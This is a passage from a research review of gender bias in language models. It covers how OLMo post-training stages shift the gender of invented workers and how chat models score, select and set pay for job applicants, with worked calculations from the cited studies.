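| OLMo 7B (base) | 0.35 | −8.5 | 16 to 25 |
| OLMo 7B SFT | 0.21 | +10.5 | 36 to 44 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | 0.25 | +27.1 | 52 to 61 |

The last column is a rough estimate from the published figures. In Dolma, only 28 of the 220 jobs appear more often with female words than with male ones, and homemaker has the highest female share, at 84.8 percent. An STA of 0.25 would put women's average share at 25 percent if every job leaned male, or at 34 percent if all 28 exceptions had the same female share as homemaker. The other rows add the measured change to these figures.

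The corpus and the Instruct model have the same STA, although the corpus is mostly male and the Instruct model is, on this estimate, slightly more female than male. The score doesn't show this reversal because it doesn't indicate which gender is more common. In engineering, for example, the base model's score of 0.38 corresponds to about 12 percent women, while the Instruct model's 0.20 corresponds to about 70 percent.

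Women's share of each job in the base model's output closely follows their share in Dolma, its training corpus, but is about 8.5 points lower on average. This held across all the prompts and sampling settings, which together explained less than 3 percent of the variation in women's share. OLMo 7B is a direct example of a model learning a skew from its training text and adding to it, which researchers could only suspect with GPT-2.

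The corpus count has some weaknesses. It counts "The nurse thanked him" as a male mention of a nurse, for example. Men appear in more of the text overall, so such errors probably make many jobs look more male than they are in the text. Some job words, such as "driver", "model" and "conductor", also have other meanings.

### Professional jobs change more than manual ones

The tuned models raised women's share in most fields, but by very different amounts. The table shows the change from Dolma in percentage points for seven of the 22 sectors.

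| Sector | Base | SFT | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life and social science | −5.4 | +31.6 | +51.8 |
| Architecture and engineering | −7.1 | +20.7 | +50.9 |
| Computing and mathematics | −5.7 | +18.5 | +46.6 |
| Healthcare practitioners | −12.6 | +19.1 | +37.0 |
| Cleaning | +2.7 | +11.2 | +29.3 |
| Construction and extraction | −7.3 | +4.9 | +10.0 |
| Installation and repair | −14.1 | −3.4 | +7.1 |

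This is the same divide between professional and manual work that appears in stories written by commercial chat models. It also shows up in the odds, so it isn't simply a result of small shares having less room to move in percentage points. Women's share in construction rises from about 13 percent in Dolma to 23 percent in the Instruct model, which doubles the odds, while in engineering it rises from about 19 to 70 percent, which multiplies the odds by ten.

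Averaged over the 22 sectors, the base model's STA score is about 0.26, below the published average of 0.35 over all jobs, probably because mostly male and mostly female jobs cancel out within a sector. If 80 percent of one job's mentions are female and 20 percent of another's are, the pair averages to an even split and scores 0, though each job alone would score 0.3. The SFT model's score of 0.03 for arts and media, a sector of more than 50 jobs, therefore doesn't mean that each of those jobs is balanced.

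Thaler and colleagues attribute the larger share of women in the tuned models to the tuning data. The SFT model was trained on the Tulu 2 mixture, in which 61 percent of gendered mentions are male and 39 percent female, a more even split than Dolma's. The SFT model's overall share of women fits this explanation, since its estimated range includes 39 percent.

The results by sector don't fit this explanation. If the model had simply copied the gender split of its tuning examples job by job, women's share should have risen more in installation and repair, which is 52 percent female in the Tulu mixture, than in computing and mathematics, which is 72 percent male. Instead, women's share rose by 18 points in computing and mathematics, while installation and repair was the only sector where the SFT model wrote about a smaller share of women than appears in Dolma.

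For the Instruct model, the explanation is based on UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferred and rejected answers. Both kinds mention men more than women, but the average imbalance is 12.8 percent in preferred answers and 20.4 percent in rejected ones. DPO trains on the contrast between the two, so it could push a model towards women even though male words outnumber female words in both sets. The mechanism is reasonable, but nobody retrained the model on balanced pairs to check whether the effect disappeared.

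Some of the jump between the base model and the SFT version could also come from a change of prompt. A base model can't follow instructions, so the researchers gave it sentence openings such as "The engineer works", but gave the tuned models requests such as "Describe the profile of a person who works as an engineer". The SFT and Instruct models received identical prompts, so the further rise of 16.6 points between them is better evidence that training changed the gender balance.

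### OLMo 3 at four stages

Gadhia and colleagues followed the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, a later generation, through all four stages. They asked for short narratives about workers in 15 occupations, with and without a university degree. Two thirds of the prompts stated the worker's gender. The others left the model to "fill in any missing details (for example: name, gender, ethnicity)", and the researchers generated twice as many narratives from each of these. Across four temperatures, this produced 9,600 narratives from each type of prompt, or 19,200 in all.

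For the prompts without a stated gender, the researchers had Google's Flan-T5 XL model read each narrative and decide whether its subject was male, female or neither. They dropped the narratives without a clear gender and fitted a logistic regression to the rest:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{woman})}{P(\text{man})}=\alpha_0+\alpha_{\text{stage}}+\alpha_{\text{job}}+\alpha_{\text{degree}}+\alpha_{\text{temperature}}$$

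Each stage multiplies the base model's odds that a character is a woman by e raised to the power of that stage's coefficient. The last two columns apply these factors to two hypothetical jobs, in which the base model makes 40 percent and 2 percent of the characters women.

| Stage | Odds relative to base | 95 percent interval | Women, starting from 40 percent | Women, starting from 2 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
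| SFT | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 | 61 | 4.5 |
| DPO | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 | 65 | 5.4 |
| RLVR | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 | 68 | 6.0 |

All three tuned checkpoints clearly produce more women than the base model does. Most of the increase comes with SFT. The evidence that each later stage adds more is weaker, because the intervals overlap heavily and the later increases could be noise.

The differences between jobs are far larger than those between stages. The odds that a character is a woman are 8.21 times as high for secretaries as for artists and 7.40 times as high for nurses, but 0.14 times as high for programmers, 0.016 for mechanics and 0.006 for carpenters. If half of the artists were women, about 89 percent of the secretaries would be, and fewer than 1 percent of the carpenters. Higher temperatures lowered these odds, which suggests that a female character is often the model's most probable choice.

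The regression fits one factor per job for all four checkpoints together, so it can't show by itself that these stereotypes survived post-training. A separate chart of the results by stage shows that, after post-training, the most male-dominated jobs are still the least likely to have a female character. In the other jobs, women's share of characters is above the US figure, and the excess grows with each stage.

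Some of those US figures match the occupations only roughly. Gadhia and colleagues compared "entrepreneur" with a catch-all category of managers, and "scientist" with all life, physical and social science occupations. The mismatch matters little for carpenters and nurses, which have close counterparts in the US data.

### Looking for the cause in the tuning data

The SFT stage used Dolci-Instruct-SFT, a public collection of about 2.1 million instructions and responses. Gadhia and colleagues counted 2,412,130 female words in it and 2,239,724 male ones, a surplus of 7.7 percent. They also ran a classifier on mentions of people in the 15 jobs, and it labeled most of them male. They conclude that neither result accounts for the rise in female characters. The 7.7 percent surplus looks too small to multiply the odds by 2.31, and the job mentions point in the opposite direction.

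This doesn't rule out the SFT data as the cause. The word list covers pronouns, titles and family terms but not first names, so a story about an engineer called Maria might add little to the count. The classifier also covered only the user's side of each exchange, whereas in supervised fine-tuning developers normally train the model to produce the answers. If users mostly ask about male engineers while the sample answers invent female ones, the audit would show a male skew even though the model was being trained to write about female engineers. Counting male and female characters in the answers alone, using first names as well as the word list, would be a better test. The DPO and RLVR data would need the same test.

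### When the prompt states the gender

Gadhia and colleagues measured how varied the content was in stories with a stated gender, using the distances between the stories' embeddings. In the base model, stories about women were more varied than stories about men by 0.23 standard deviations. SFT increased the variety of stories about men by 0.99 standard deviations but of stories about women by only 0.27, which left the stories about women about half a standard deviation less varied. The gap was about as large after DPO and RLVR.

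Stories about both sexes became less positive after post-training, perhaps because the prompt asks for challenges as well as aspirations and the tuned models follow it more closely. Sentiment fell more for men than for women at the SFT stage, by 1.35 standard deviations compared with 0.89. Occupation made a bigger difference than gender to how favourably the model portrayed people. Regard, the measure of this that Sheng and colleagues introduced for GPT-2, was 2.15 standard deviations higher for teachers than for mechanics, about ten times the gap between women and men in the base model.

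### Why the two base models disagree

OLMo 7B's base model wrote about women less often than their share of the US workforce in most of the 220 jobs tested. Gadhia and colleagues also tested the OLMo 3 base model on the 84 candidate jobs from which they chose their 15, and it wrote about women more often than their workforce share in nearly all of them. The same laboratory built both models, which have about the same number of parameters. The results could differ because of the corpus, the prompts or the way the researchers detected gender.

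Ai2 trained OLMo 3 on a newer collection of text, and Gadhia and colleagues did not count the job and gender words in it, as Thaler and colleagues did for Dolma. Recent text may include more writing by chatbots. Chat models put women in most of their job stories, so a base model trained on such stories would learn to do the same before any post-training. This is a guess, but someone could check it using the published corpus.

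The prompts differ at least as much. Thaler and colleagues gave the base model a few words, such as "On a typical day, the engineer", which it could continue without mentioning gender. Gadhia and colleagues gave it a paragraph that introduces a realistic personal narrative and lists gender and ethnicity among the details to fill in. In ordinary web text, a writer who raises both subjects may well be about to describe someone other than a white man. Wording made little difference among Thaler and colleagues' prompts, but none of their base-model prompts mentioned gender, so that result is weak evidence about prompts that do.

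GPT-2 XL wrote mostly about men when Chen and colleagues gave it a story prompt, so a story prompt alone doesn't make every base model write about women. That result makes the newer corpus a more plausible part of the explanation, although their prompt didn't mention gender either.

The detection methods also differ widely. Thaler and colleagues kept a response only if all its gendered words belonged to one sex. This rule would exclude a story about a woman and her husband, or a man and his wife. If a model mentions relatives more often when it writes about women, the rule would remove more stories about women than about men. It would also exclude any story in which only a first name reveals the gender.

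Flan-T5 could use names, but it also made mistakes. The researchers checked it on the narratives with a stated gender, and it gave the right answer for 90.5 percent, the wrong gender for 5.5 percent and no gender for the rest. Some of the answers counted as wrong may have matched the text, since a model writing a narrative can ignore the gender in its prompt. If such errors were equally common for both sexes, a true share of 20 percent women would be measured as about 23 percent, so errors of this size can't make a shortage of women look like a surplus.

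That leaves the corpus and the prompt as the main candidates, though the discarded texts may also contribute. Running both sets of prompts on both base models and classifying all the output the same way would separate their effects. Both models are public and small enough to run on a single good graphics card.

Until someone runs it, the two studies only partly support carry-over between the OLMo generations. The ranking of jobs appears to carry over, with manual jobs at the male end in both generations, and so does the effect of post-training, which raised women's share each time. The base model's overall lean does not carry over, at least under these prompts.

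### Whether other models behave like OLMo

Studying a single model family can show that an effect occurs, but not how common it is. For example, it can show that post-training changes the gender a model gives to invented workers, even when the network's design stays the same. Each of these OLMo checkpoints also comes from a single training run, so part of any difference between stages may be chance.

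The same training stage can also have different effects on different models. Ai2 post-trained OLMo 3 models in two ways, one for ordinary assistants and one for models that reason at length. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) traces a preference for harmless options through both. The preference jumps at the DPO stage in the 32-billion-parameter assistant version, but stays close to the base model's level throughout in the reasoning version, which goes through the same stages. This is likely because the assistant's DPO pairs rank chat answers, while the reasoning version's pairs rank reasoning. The finding that SFT brings in more women may likewise apply only to tuning sets that resemble Ai2's.

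The choice of task matters too. Post-training made a smaller OLMo 3 invent many more women, but it didn't make the 32-billion-parameter version more likely to pick a woman for an interview. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had models choose which of two applicants to interview and used names to signal gender. In the larger OLMo, a woman's name raised the chance of selection by 2.6 percentage points in the base model, 2.6 after SFT, 2.3 after DPO and 2.4 in the finished model. The test could detect a change, since the penalty for older applicants doubled from 5 to 10 points at the SFT stage.

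Bone and colleagues also compared base and post-trained versions of ten models from different developers. Post-training had no uniform effect on gender in this task. Women's advantage grew by at least a percentage point in four models, shrank in three and hardly changed in three. The average increase was 1.1 points, but it falls to 0.5 without Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 3, where the advantage rose from 3.3 to 9.8 points.

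### Base model or tuning data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied which training stage matters most for biases in general. They tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B, on both their own instruction data and each other's. They repeated every combination with three seeds and scored the resulting models on 32 cognitive biases, including stereotyping. The models' scores grouped mainly by base model rather than by tuning data.

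The silhouette score, which measures how well a grouping fits on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.104 for grouping by base model and 0.028 for grouping by tuning data. Both scores are low, so the groups overlap considerably. Itzhak and colleagues used a form of tuning that adjusts only a small set of added parameters, which might have limited the tuning's influence, but they found the same pattern in fully tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. *Aligning to What?* (2025) reports something similar for covert bias linked to African American English, including in employment. Llama 3 and Mistral started with very different patterns, and preference training on several datasets changed neither much.

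These results are compatible with the large rise in female characters in OLMo, because post-training can change how often a model writes about women overall without changing its profile of biases or its ranking of jobs.

In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) offer one way to tell the two apart. They tested the same four checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B on 4,442 open-ended choices, such as naming a random butterfly. They counted a preference as a bias if the model gave the same answer at least 20 times out of 30. They then put the question in 30 everyday scenarios, and called the bias deep if the answer mostly stayed the same and shallow if it didn't. The SFT checkpoint nearly always answered with the monarch when asked for a butterfly, whatever the scenario. It usually answered with 42 when asked for a random number, but rarely did so when the number was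 for something like a raffle ticket.

| Checkpoint | Deep biases (percent of questions) | Shallow biases (percent of questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| SFT | 10.8 | 25.0 |
| RLVR | 12.6 | 38.9 |

Most deep biases were thus already present after pretraining, and post-training added mainly shallow ones. If gender bias followed the same pattern, the association of carpenters with men would be deep, while the general tilt towards women would be shallow, so a different prompt could remove it. Vo and colleagues didn't study gender, but their method would suit this question well.

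Model families also differ in how much their biases depend on particular parts of the network. Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, searched three finished models for the individual units that contribute most to stereotyped answers about gender, age, religion and other traits. Most of these units were in the deepest layers, close to the output. Silencing them lowered the bias score by 26 percent in OLMo 3, 22 percent in Google's Gemma 3 and 85 percent in Llama 3.1. The scores combine seven kinds of bias in four languages and don't isolate job stereotypes.

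The OLMo studies of job stories all observe what changed from one training stage to the next, but none alters the training data to find out why. *Rewriting History* (2025) sets out a more direct test. The researchers pick documents that mention a profession for which a model shows gender bias, reverse the stereotypical pronouns, retrain the model and test it on 783 pairs of WinoBias sentences, with three training runs to allow for chance. Unlike the Pythia experiment, which made pronouns feminine throughout the text, this changes only documents that mention those professions. Someone could do the same with Dolci-Instruct-SFT by changing the gender of the workers in its answers and repeating the SFT stage. If the new model no longer wrote about more women than the base model does, those answers would be the cause of the shift toward women.

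## 2024 to 2026: comparing models that judge job applicants

Two models that both associate mechanics with men can still make different decisions about a woman who applies for a mechanic's job. A job association shows how a model links jobs to gender when it has little other information about a person. A model that screens applicants also has a résumé, which may outweigh that association, and post-training may have taught it to avoid discriminating.

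In most comparisons since 2024, chat models slightly favour women when screening applicants. But several models recommend lower pay for women. A November 2026 study of newer models found almost no average gender gap in screening, because women's disadvantage in male-dominated jobs offset their advantage in female-dominated ones.

### The paired-application test

Researchers borrowed their main method from studies of human employers. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, point to a well-known experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who sent out identical résumés under different names to measure racial discrimination. With a language model, the test works like this:

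1. The researchers take a résumé and a job.
2. They make copies that differ only in the applicant's name, pronouns or stated gender.
3. They have the model judge each copy in a separate conversation.
4. They average the differences over many résumés, names and jobs.

The copies differ only in the name or the gender label, so a consistent gap between them must come from that difference. A name can also suggest age, class or ethnicity, so researchers use many names for each gender. Names may produce weaker effects than labels, as they did in GPT-2.

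A model can judge applicants by giving each a score, answering yes or no, or choosing between two of them. The same model can favour men in one of these formats and women in another.

### Scores by gender and race

An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100 for 20 entry-level jobs. They drew each applicant's experience, education and skills at random from real-world distributions and added a randomly chosen name, rather than making matched copies. With so many résumés, the gender and racial groups should have nearly equal qualifications on average.

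The table shows each group's average score relative to white men, after adjustment for the contents of the résumés.

| | Men | Women | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0 | +0.223 | +0.223 |
| Black | −0.303 | +0.379 | +0.682 |
| Black minus white | −0.303 | +0.156 | |

Being Black lowers a man's score but raises a woman's. If the effects of race and gender simply added up, Black women would score 0.223 − 0.303 = −0.080, slightly below white men. They actually score 0.379 above them, so the interaction effect is

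$$0.379-(0.223-0.303)=0.459$$

which is larger than either of the separate effects. In Kirk and colleagues' test of GPT-2, interactions had mattered far less than gender for the average job.

Analyzing race and gender separately would miss most of this. An and colleagues also report that Black applicants as a whole score only 0.074 points below white applicants, but that small gap is roughly the average of a 0.303-point penalty for Black men and a 0.156-point bonus for Black women. Crenshaw's argument about combined identities applies here too, although the disadvantaged group is Black men rather than Black women.

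The gaps are tiny on a 100-point scale. GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so an average difference of 0.379 points is equivalent to raising about one résumé in 13 by five points. But gaps this small can still affect who passes a cutoff. If employers accepted applicants who scored at least 80, about 35 percent would pass. Compared with similar white men, Black women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass, white women 1.4 points more likely and Black men 1.4 points less likely.

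Women scored higher than men both in jobs with an above-median share of women and in the other jobs. The pattern also held when the researchers added a full job advertisement to the prompt, with or without an equal-opportunity statement. GPT-3.5 favoured women more strongly for applicants from California and New York than for those from Florida, Georgia and Texas, but five states are too few to attribute this difference to politics.

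An and colleagues later extended the test to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B and published the results in PNAS Nexus. Their summary for VoxDev, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), reports that all five models gave women higher scores. It is less clear about Black men. It states that "most" models scored them below white men, but also describes the pattern as consistent across all five. The interaction between race and gender therefore seems to carry over to at least three of the models. The size of the gaps varied.

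The summary also estimates that such biases could affect 820,000 white women, 190,000 Black women and 150,000 Black men in the United States, even if employers used the models only for entry-level jobs. That seems too high, because if 820,000 is 1.4 percent of a group, the group has about 59 million people, roughly the number of white women in the whole US labour force.

The result on Black men has some support from a different kind of system. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* describes a simulation in which language models ranked résumés by how well they matched a job description. Some of the systems discriminated significantly by gender and race, especially against Black men.

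### How many models favour women

*JobFair* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models on real, anonymised résumés from healthcare, finance and construction. Seven were significantly biased against men in at least one industry, most of all in healthcare. According to *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), which reviews this work, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were biased in all three industries.

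*JobFair* also addresses why the bias occurs. If a model used gender to guess at information missing from a résumé, the gender gap should change with how much the résumé reveals. In eight of the ten models, the gap stayed about the same, so these models seem to respond to gender directly rather than use it to infer what is missing.

Rozado (2025), in *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, had 22 models choose between an applicant with a man's first name and one with a woman's for jobs in 70 professions. Each pair of résumés appeared twice, with the names swapped the second time, so a model that ignored the names would choose men and women equally often. All 22 models favoured women overall.

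Forcing a model to choose between two applicants may exaggerate its gender preference. Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* reports that models favoured female names in paired choices but treated men and women almost equally when rating résumés one at a time. If two applicants are equally good, a very slight preference could settle every choice but would barely change a score.

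A yes-or-no test of 13 models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) gave more mixed results. Ten models accepted women significantly more often than men, with gaps ranging from 0.18 percentage points in Gemma 4 31B to 5.80 points in Claude 3 Haiku. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini showed no gap. Only GPT-3.5 favoured men, by 1.92 points.

GPT-3.5 accepted only the man in 1,750 pairs of applications and only the woman in 827. The difference of 923 pairs is 1.92 percent of the total, so there must have been about 48,000 pairs. The applicant's gender therefore changed the answer in only about 5 percent of them.

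The same model, GPT-3.5, had favoured women in An and colleagues' scoring test and in *JobFair*. The résumés, the questions and possibly the model version differed between the tests, so it isn't clear which of these reversed the result. If the direction of one model's bias can change between tests, comparing two models is of little use unless both were given the same test.

Many researchers suspect that developers overcorrected during post-training. An and colleagues and Gerszberg and colleagues raise this possibility, and Wang and colleagues write of "overdebiasing". But in Bone and colleagues' interview test, the base version of the larger OLMo 3 already preferred women, so post-training can't have caused that preference. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 models across 177 occupations and conclude that alignment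 increases the weight of these traits in hiring decisions. Post-training could increase the weight of gender in many models without being the original source of the preference for women.

### The order of the applicants

Most of Rozado's models also favoured whichever applicant came first in the prompt. Position bias can be far stronger than gender bias. *Fragile preferences* compared the two biases in three models. It first had each model choose between applicants of the same gender to find which position the model favoured.

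| Model | Chose the favoured position, same gender (percent) | Chose the favoured position, man against woman (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 93.6 | 92.8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 87.6 | 84.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 89.2 | 72.3 |

GPT-4o mini chose the woman 54.8 percent of the time, which sounds like a mild preference that affects everyone slightly. The position figures give a different picture. Suppose that the woman had the favoured position in half of the trials, and that both percentages describe the same trials. If *w* is how often a woman wins from the favoured position and *m* is how often a man does, then

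$$\frac{w+m}{2}=92.8\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{w+(100-m)}{2}=54.8$$

The solution is *w* = 97.6 and *m* = 88.0. From the unfavoured position, a woman wins 12 percent of the time and a man 2.4 percent. Gender has a large effect, but mainly in the few cases that position doesn't decide.

A test that always listed the man first would mostly measure the effect of position. Even when a test balances the order, a model's gender preference can look weak because position determines most of its choices. Two models with equally strong gender preferences could therefore show different gender gaps only because one is more sensitive to order. Scoring each résumé separately avoids this problem.

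### Hired more often but offered less

Gerszberg and colleagues asked seven models to act as a hiring manager: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral, Gemini and three sizes of Llama 2. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were behind ChatGPT, although the paper's subtitle is "When ChatGPT Becomes a Hiring Manager". The paper appeared in 2026 but is based on Gerszberg's 2024 master's thesis, so the models are from 2023 and early 2024.

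The researchers used 120 real résumés. In one version of the test, the names on them came from a set of 25 popular men's names and 25 popular women's names. In the other, the résumés had gender-neutral names followed by "he/him", "she/her" or "they/them". Each model rated how qualified the applicant was, decided whether to hire them and named a salary, in separate conversations. Including variations in the prompt, most models received about 180,000 queries.

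Across all models, women were 14.46 percent more likely than otherwise identical men to get the job, so if the models hired 50 percent of men, they would hire about 57 percent of women. The models also rated women as more qualified. But five of the seven models, all except GPT-4 and Gemini, offered women less money on average.

The pay gap was small, at under 3 cents on the dollar over all industries combined. In the most extreme case, Mistral offered women in consulting 89 cents for every dollar it offered men. Gerszberg and colleagues contrast this with the 84 cents that American women working full time earn for every dollar paid to men. The comparison is loose because the American figure covers people in different jobs, while the models were given identical résumés.

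In Llama 2 7B and Mistral, the pay gap was about twice as large with pronouns as with gendered names. Non-binary applicants tended to get the highest qualification ratings, but whether they were hired more often or paid more than men varied by model.

The researchers also tried asking for reasons and adding a statement about diversity, equity and inclusion. Neither consistently reduced the bias, though asking for reasons made the models 15 to 40 percent less likely to hire anyone. The effect of these prompts is hard to judge because the bias measure is based on one minus the p-value of the difference between genders, which reflects how certain a gap is rather than its size. With thousands of answers, even a one-cent pay gap can be statistically significant, so a prompt that reduced the gap from ten cents to one could leave the score almost unchanged.

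Newer models still recommend higher pay for men. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026), four models suggested salaries for equivalent men and women. When gender was stated, the suggested salaries were higher for men in all six combinations of occupation and age. All four models favoured men, but the average gap ranged from $1,594 in Llama 3.3 70B to $15,915 in Anthropic's Claude, so the pooled average of $5,820 doesn't describe any of them well.

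GPT-5.4-mini also recommended higher pay for men in this study, although it showed no gender gap in the yes-or-no screening test. A model that shows no gender gap on one hiring question may therefore show one on another. One plausible reason is that screening resembles the discrimination cases that developers train models to avoid, while salary suggestions draw on pay figures in the training text, where men earn more.

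### When opposite gaps cancel

None of these averages shows whether a model treats female electricians and female nurses alike. *Automating inequality?*, a study published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) in November 2026, compared 98 American occupations. Six models wrote 35,280 résumés for applicants whose gender the researchers had assigned at random, and models then assessed the résumés, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026). If the résumés were evenly divided, each model wrote 60 per occupation.

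The six models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Grok 4.1, DeepSeek 3.2 and Mistral Large 3, according to *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, a Russian news report on the study (Antipov, 2026). In women's résumés, the models put more emphasis on friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, which rarely lead to promotion. Even after the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct signs of gender, a classifier could identify the assigned gender 81 percent of the time.

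In the screening stage, women scored about 2.7 percent lower than men in occupations where women hold at most 10 percent of jobs, and higher by about the same amount in occupations where women hold over 80 percent. The average gap across all occupations was close to zero.

An invented example shows how little one can learn from that average. The table gives the percentage-point difference between women's and men's chances of passing a screen run by each of three hypothetical models.

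| Job | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrician | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Accountant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nurse | +5 | 0 | −5 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average size, ignoring direction | 3.3 | 0 | 3.3 |

All three models have an average gap of zero. Model A favours the gender that already dominates each job, Model B treats everyone equally, and Model C favours the other gender. Averaging the sizes of the gaps, ignoring their direction, would distinguish Model B from the other two, but only the gaps for individual jobs show that A and C have opposite biases.

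The average also depends on how many women apply for each job. If 50 women apply to be electricians, 150 to be accountants and 800 to be nurses, Model A raises women's average chance of passing by (−5 × 50 + 5 × 800) / 1,000 = 3.75 points. An employer that looked only at this average would conclude that the model favours women, although it puts every woman who applies to be an electrician at a disadvantage.

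In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), a collection of expert reactions to the PNAS study, Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School attributes the contradictions between earlier studies to this cancelling. It may explain some of the disagreement, but not all of it, because cancelling can't turn a set of gaps that favour men into an average that favours women. An and colleagues found higher scores for women in both halves of their list of jobs, and Rozado found a preference for women in all 22 models.

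The results are easier to reconcile if a model's general preference for one gender is separate from how that preference changes with the job. Chat models' stories show a similar pattern, with more women in most jobs but largely the same gender ranking of jobs. If Model A favoured women by an extra three points in every job, its gaps would be −2, +3 and +8, so it would favour women on average but still disadvantage female electricians. The earlier studies may have measured models with a stronger general preference for women. An and colleagues' comparison of 20 entry-level jobs, split only at the median, might also have been too coarse to reveal a penalty limited to the most male-dominated occupations.

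*Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the PNAS project, reported that models discriminated against women, particularly in male-dominated or highly unequal occupations. Most of the six models in the published study didn't exist at the time, so a change in the models could explain why that study found no average gap. In both versions, bias against women was concentrated in male-dominated jobs.

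The gap in scores arose partly because the models sometimes scored the same document differently when the researchers changed only the stated gender, and partly because of the wording that models had chosen for men and women. More detail about an applicant's education and experience made the résumés less gendered but did not remove the bias in scoring. Asking the models to be gender-neutral changed almost nothing. Telling them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20 percent, many times the gap the instruction was meant to correct.

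The differences in score were small, but in occupations where fewer than 10 percent of workers are women, women's chance of passing the first screen was 4.8 percentage points lower than men's. When many applicants have scores near the cutoff, a small deduction moves a noticeable number of them below it. This was a simulation in English based on the American labour market, so it doesn't show how many real applicants are affected.

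When told an applicant's gender, the models on average recommended 1.6 percent less pay for women, or about $79 a month on a salary of $5,000. The difference reached about $186 in occupations with especially wide real gender pay gaps. When names replaced stated gender, five of the six models still recommended less for women in those occupations, while GPT-5.4 recommended more.

Averages have also hidden disparities in hiring software that employers use. *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds* (General, 2026) describes a Stanford-led study of pymetrics, a platform for assessing applicants. Earlier audits had combined results across positions and found no significant racial disparities. The Stanford-led study compared pass rates within each position and found that about 29,000 more applications from Asian people would have advanced if they had passed at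 the same rate as the most successful racial group for that position.

### Estimates of competence inside a model

Even testing every occupation would measure only a model's outputs. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) examined the internals of three small chat models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, for signs that a person's gender, race or income affects the model's assessment of their competence.

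As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers that changes from layer to layer. Fuentes and Mueller wrote some sentences typical of an expert, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and others typical of a novice. They averaged the numbers for each set at one of the middle layers and subtracted the novice average from the expert average. The result, **e**, is a direction that separates the two sets. They could then calculate an expertise score for any new prompt from the numbers **h** at its last token:

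$$E=\frac{\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{e}}{\lVert\mathbf{e}\rVert}$$

A higher score means that the model's internal state is further towards the expert side.

Each test prompt combined a work question with a remark about the user, using 100 questions from each of 20 professions. One prompt was a question about how to reverse a linked list (a way of storing data), followed by a statement that the user was a woman and a developer. The researchers compared the expertise score with the reading level of the model's answer, based on sentence length, word length and the share of uncommon words, assuming that a model would write more complex text for someone it took to be an expert.

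The expertise score was generally higher for adults than for children, and higher for people who named a relevant profession, as it should be. But it also varied with traits that shouldn't matter, such as race and income. Gemma 2 2B gave higher scores to White and Black users than to Hispanic and Asian users, while Gemma 2 9B gave high scores to Hispanic, Black and low-income users. The reading level changed with income but hardly changed with race or gender. Stating the user's profession reduced the differences in expertise score in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3, but often increased them in Gemma 2 9B.

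To test whether the direction affects decisions, Fuentes and Mueller gave the models 111 résumés for an IT job and pushed the models' internal states towards the expert or novice side. The table shows the percentage of applicants each model would hire.

| Model | Pushed towards novice | No change | Pushed towards expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.8 | 49.6 | 74.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.7 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
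| Llama 3 8B | 41.2 | 95.3 | 98.9 |

The push can change hiring decisions, at least towards rejection. But the researchers chose how hard to push, so this doesn't show that the differences between groups are large enough to change decisions on their own. In the Gemma models, the expertise score was related to whether they hired an applicant, but Llama's decisions seemed to depend on other things.

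The contrast between internal bias and neutral output is also less certain than it seems. Two answers can have the same reading level even if one gives better advice, so comparing reading levels could miss a gap in quality. The direction comes from a few handwritten sentences, so it might capture confidence or formality as well as expertise. There is less evidence on gender than on race and income, and much of it concerns particular professions, where differences can disappear in the average across all 20.

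Two sizes of Gemma 2 favoured different groups internally, although neither varied the reading level of its output much by race. Similar outputs are therefore weak evidence that two models share the same associations. The sizes of the internal gaps aren't directly comparable, because each model has its own direction and scale.

### Whether models reject the same people

An applicant who fails one biased screen can apply elsewhere, but that helps only if the next employer's model doesn't have the same bias. Suppose men apply to six employers, each with a different model, and pass each screen 35 percent of the time. Suppose also that women's pass rate differs from men's by 4.8 points, the gap that the PNAS study found in the most male-dominated occupations.

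| Six screens | Men rejected by all (percent) | Women rejected by all (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent decisions, all six models biased against women | 7.5 | 11.6 |
| Independent decisions, three models biased against women and three towards them | 7.5 | 7.4 |
| Identical decisions, all six models biased against women | 65.0 | 69.8 |

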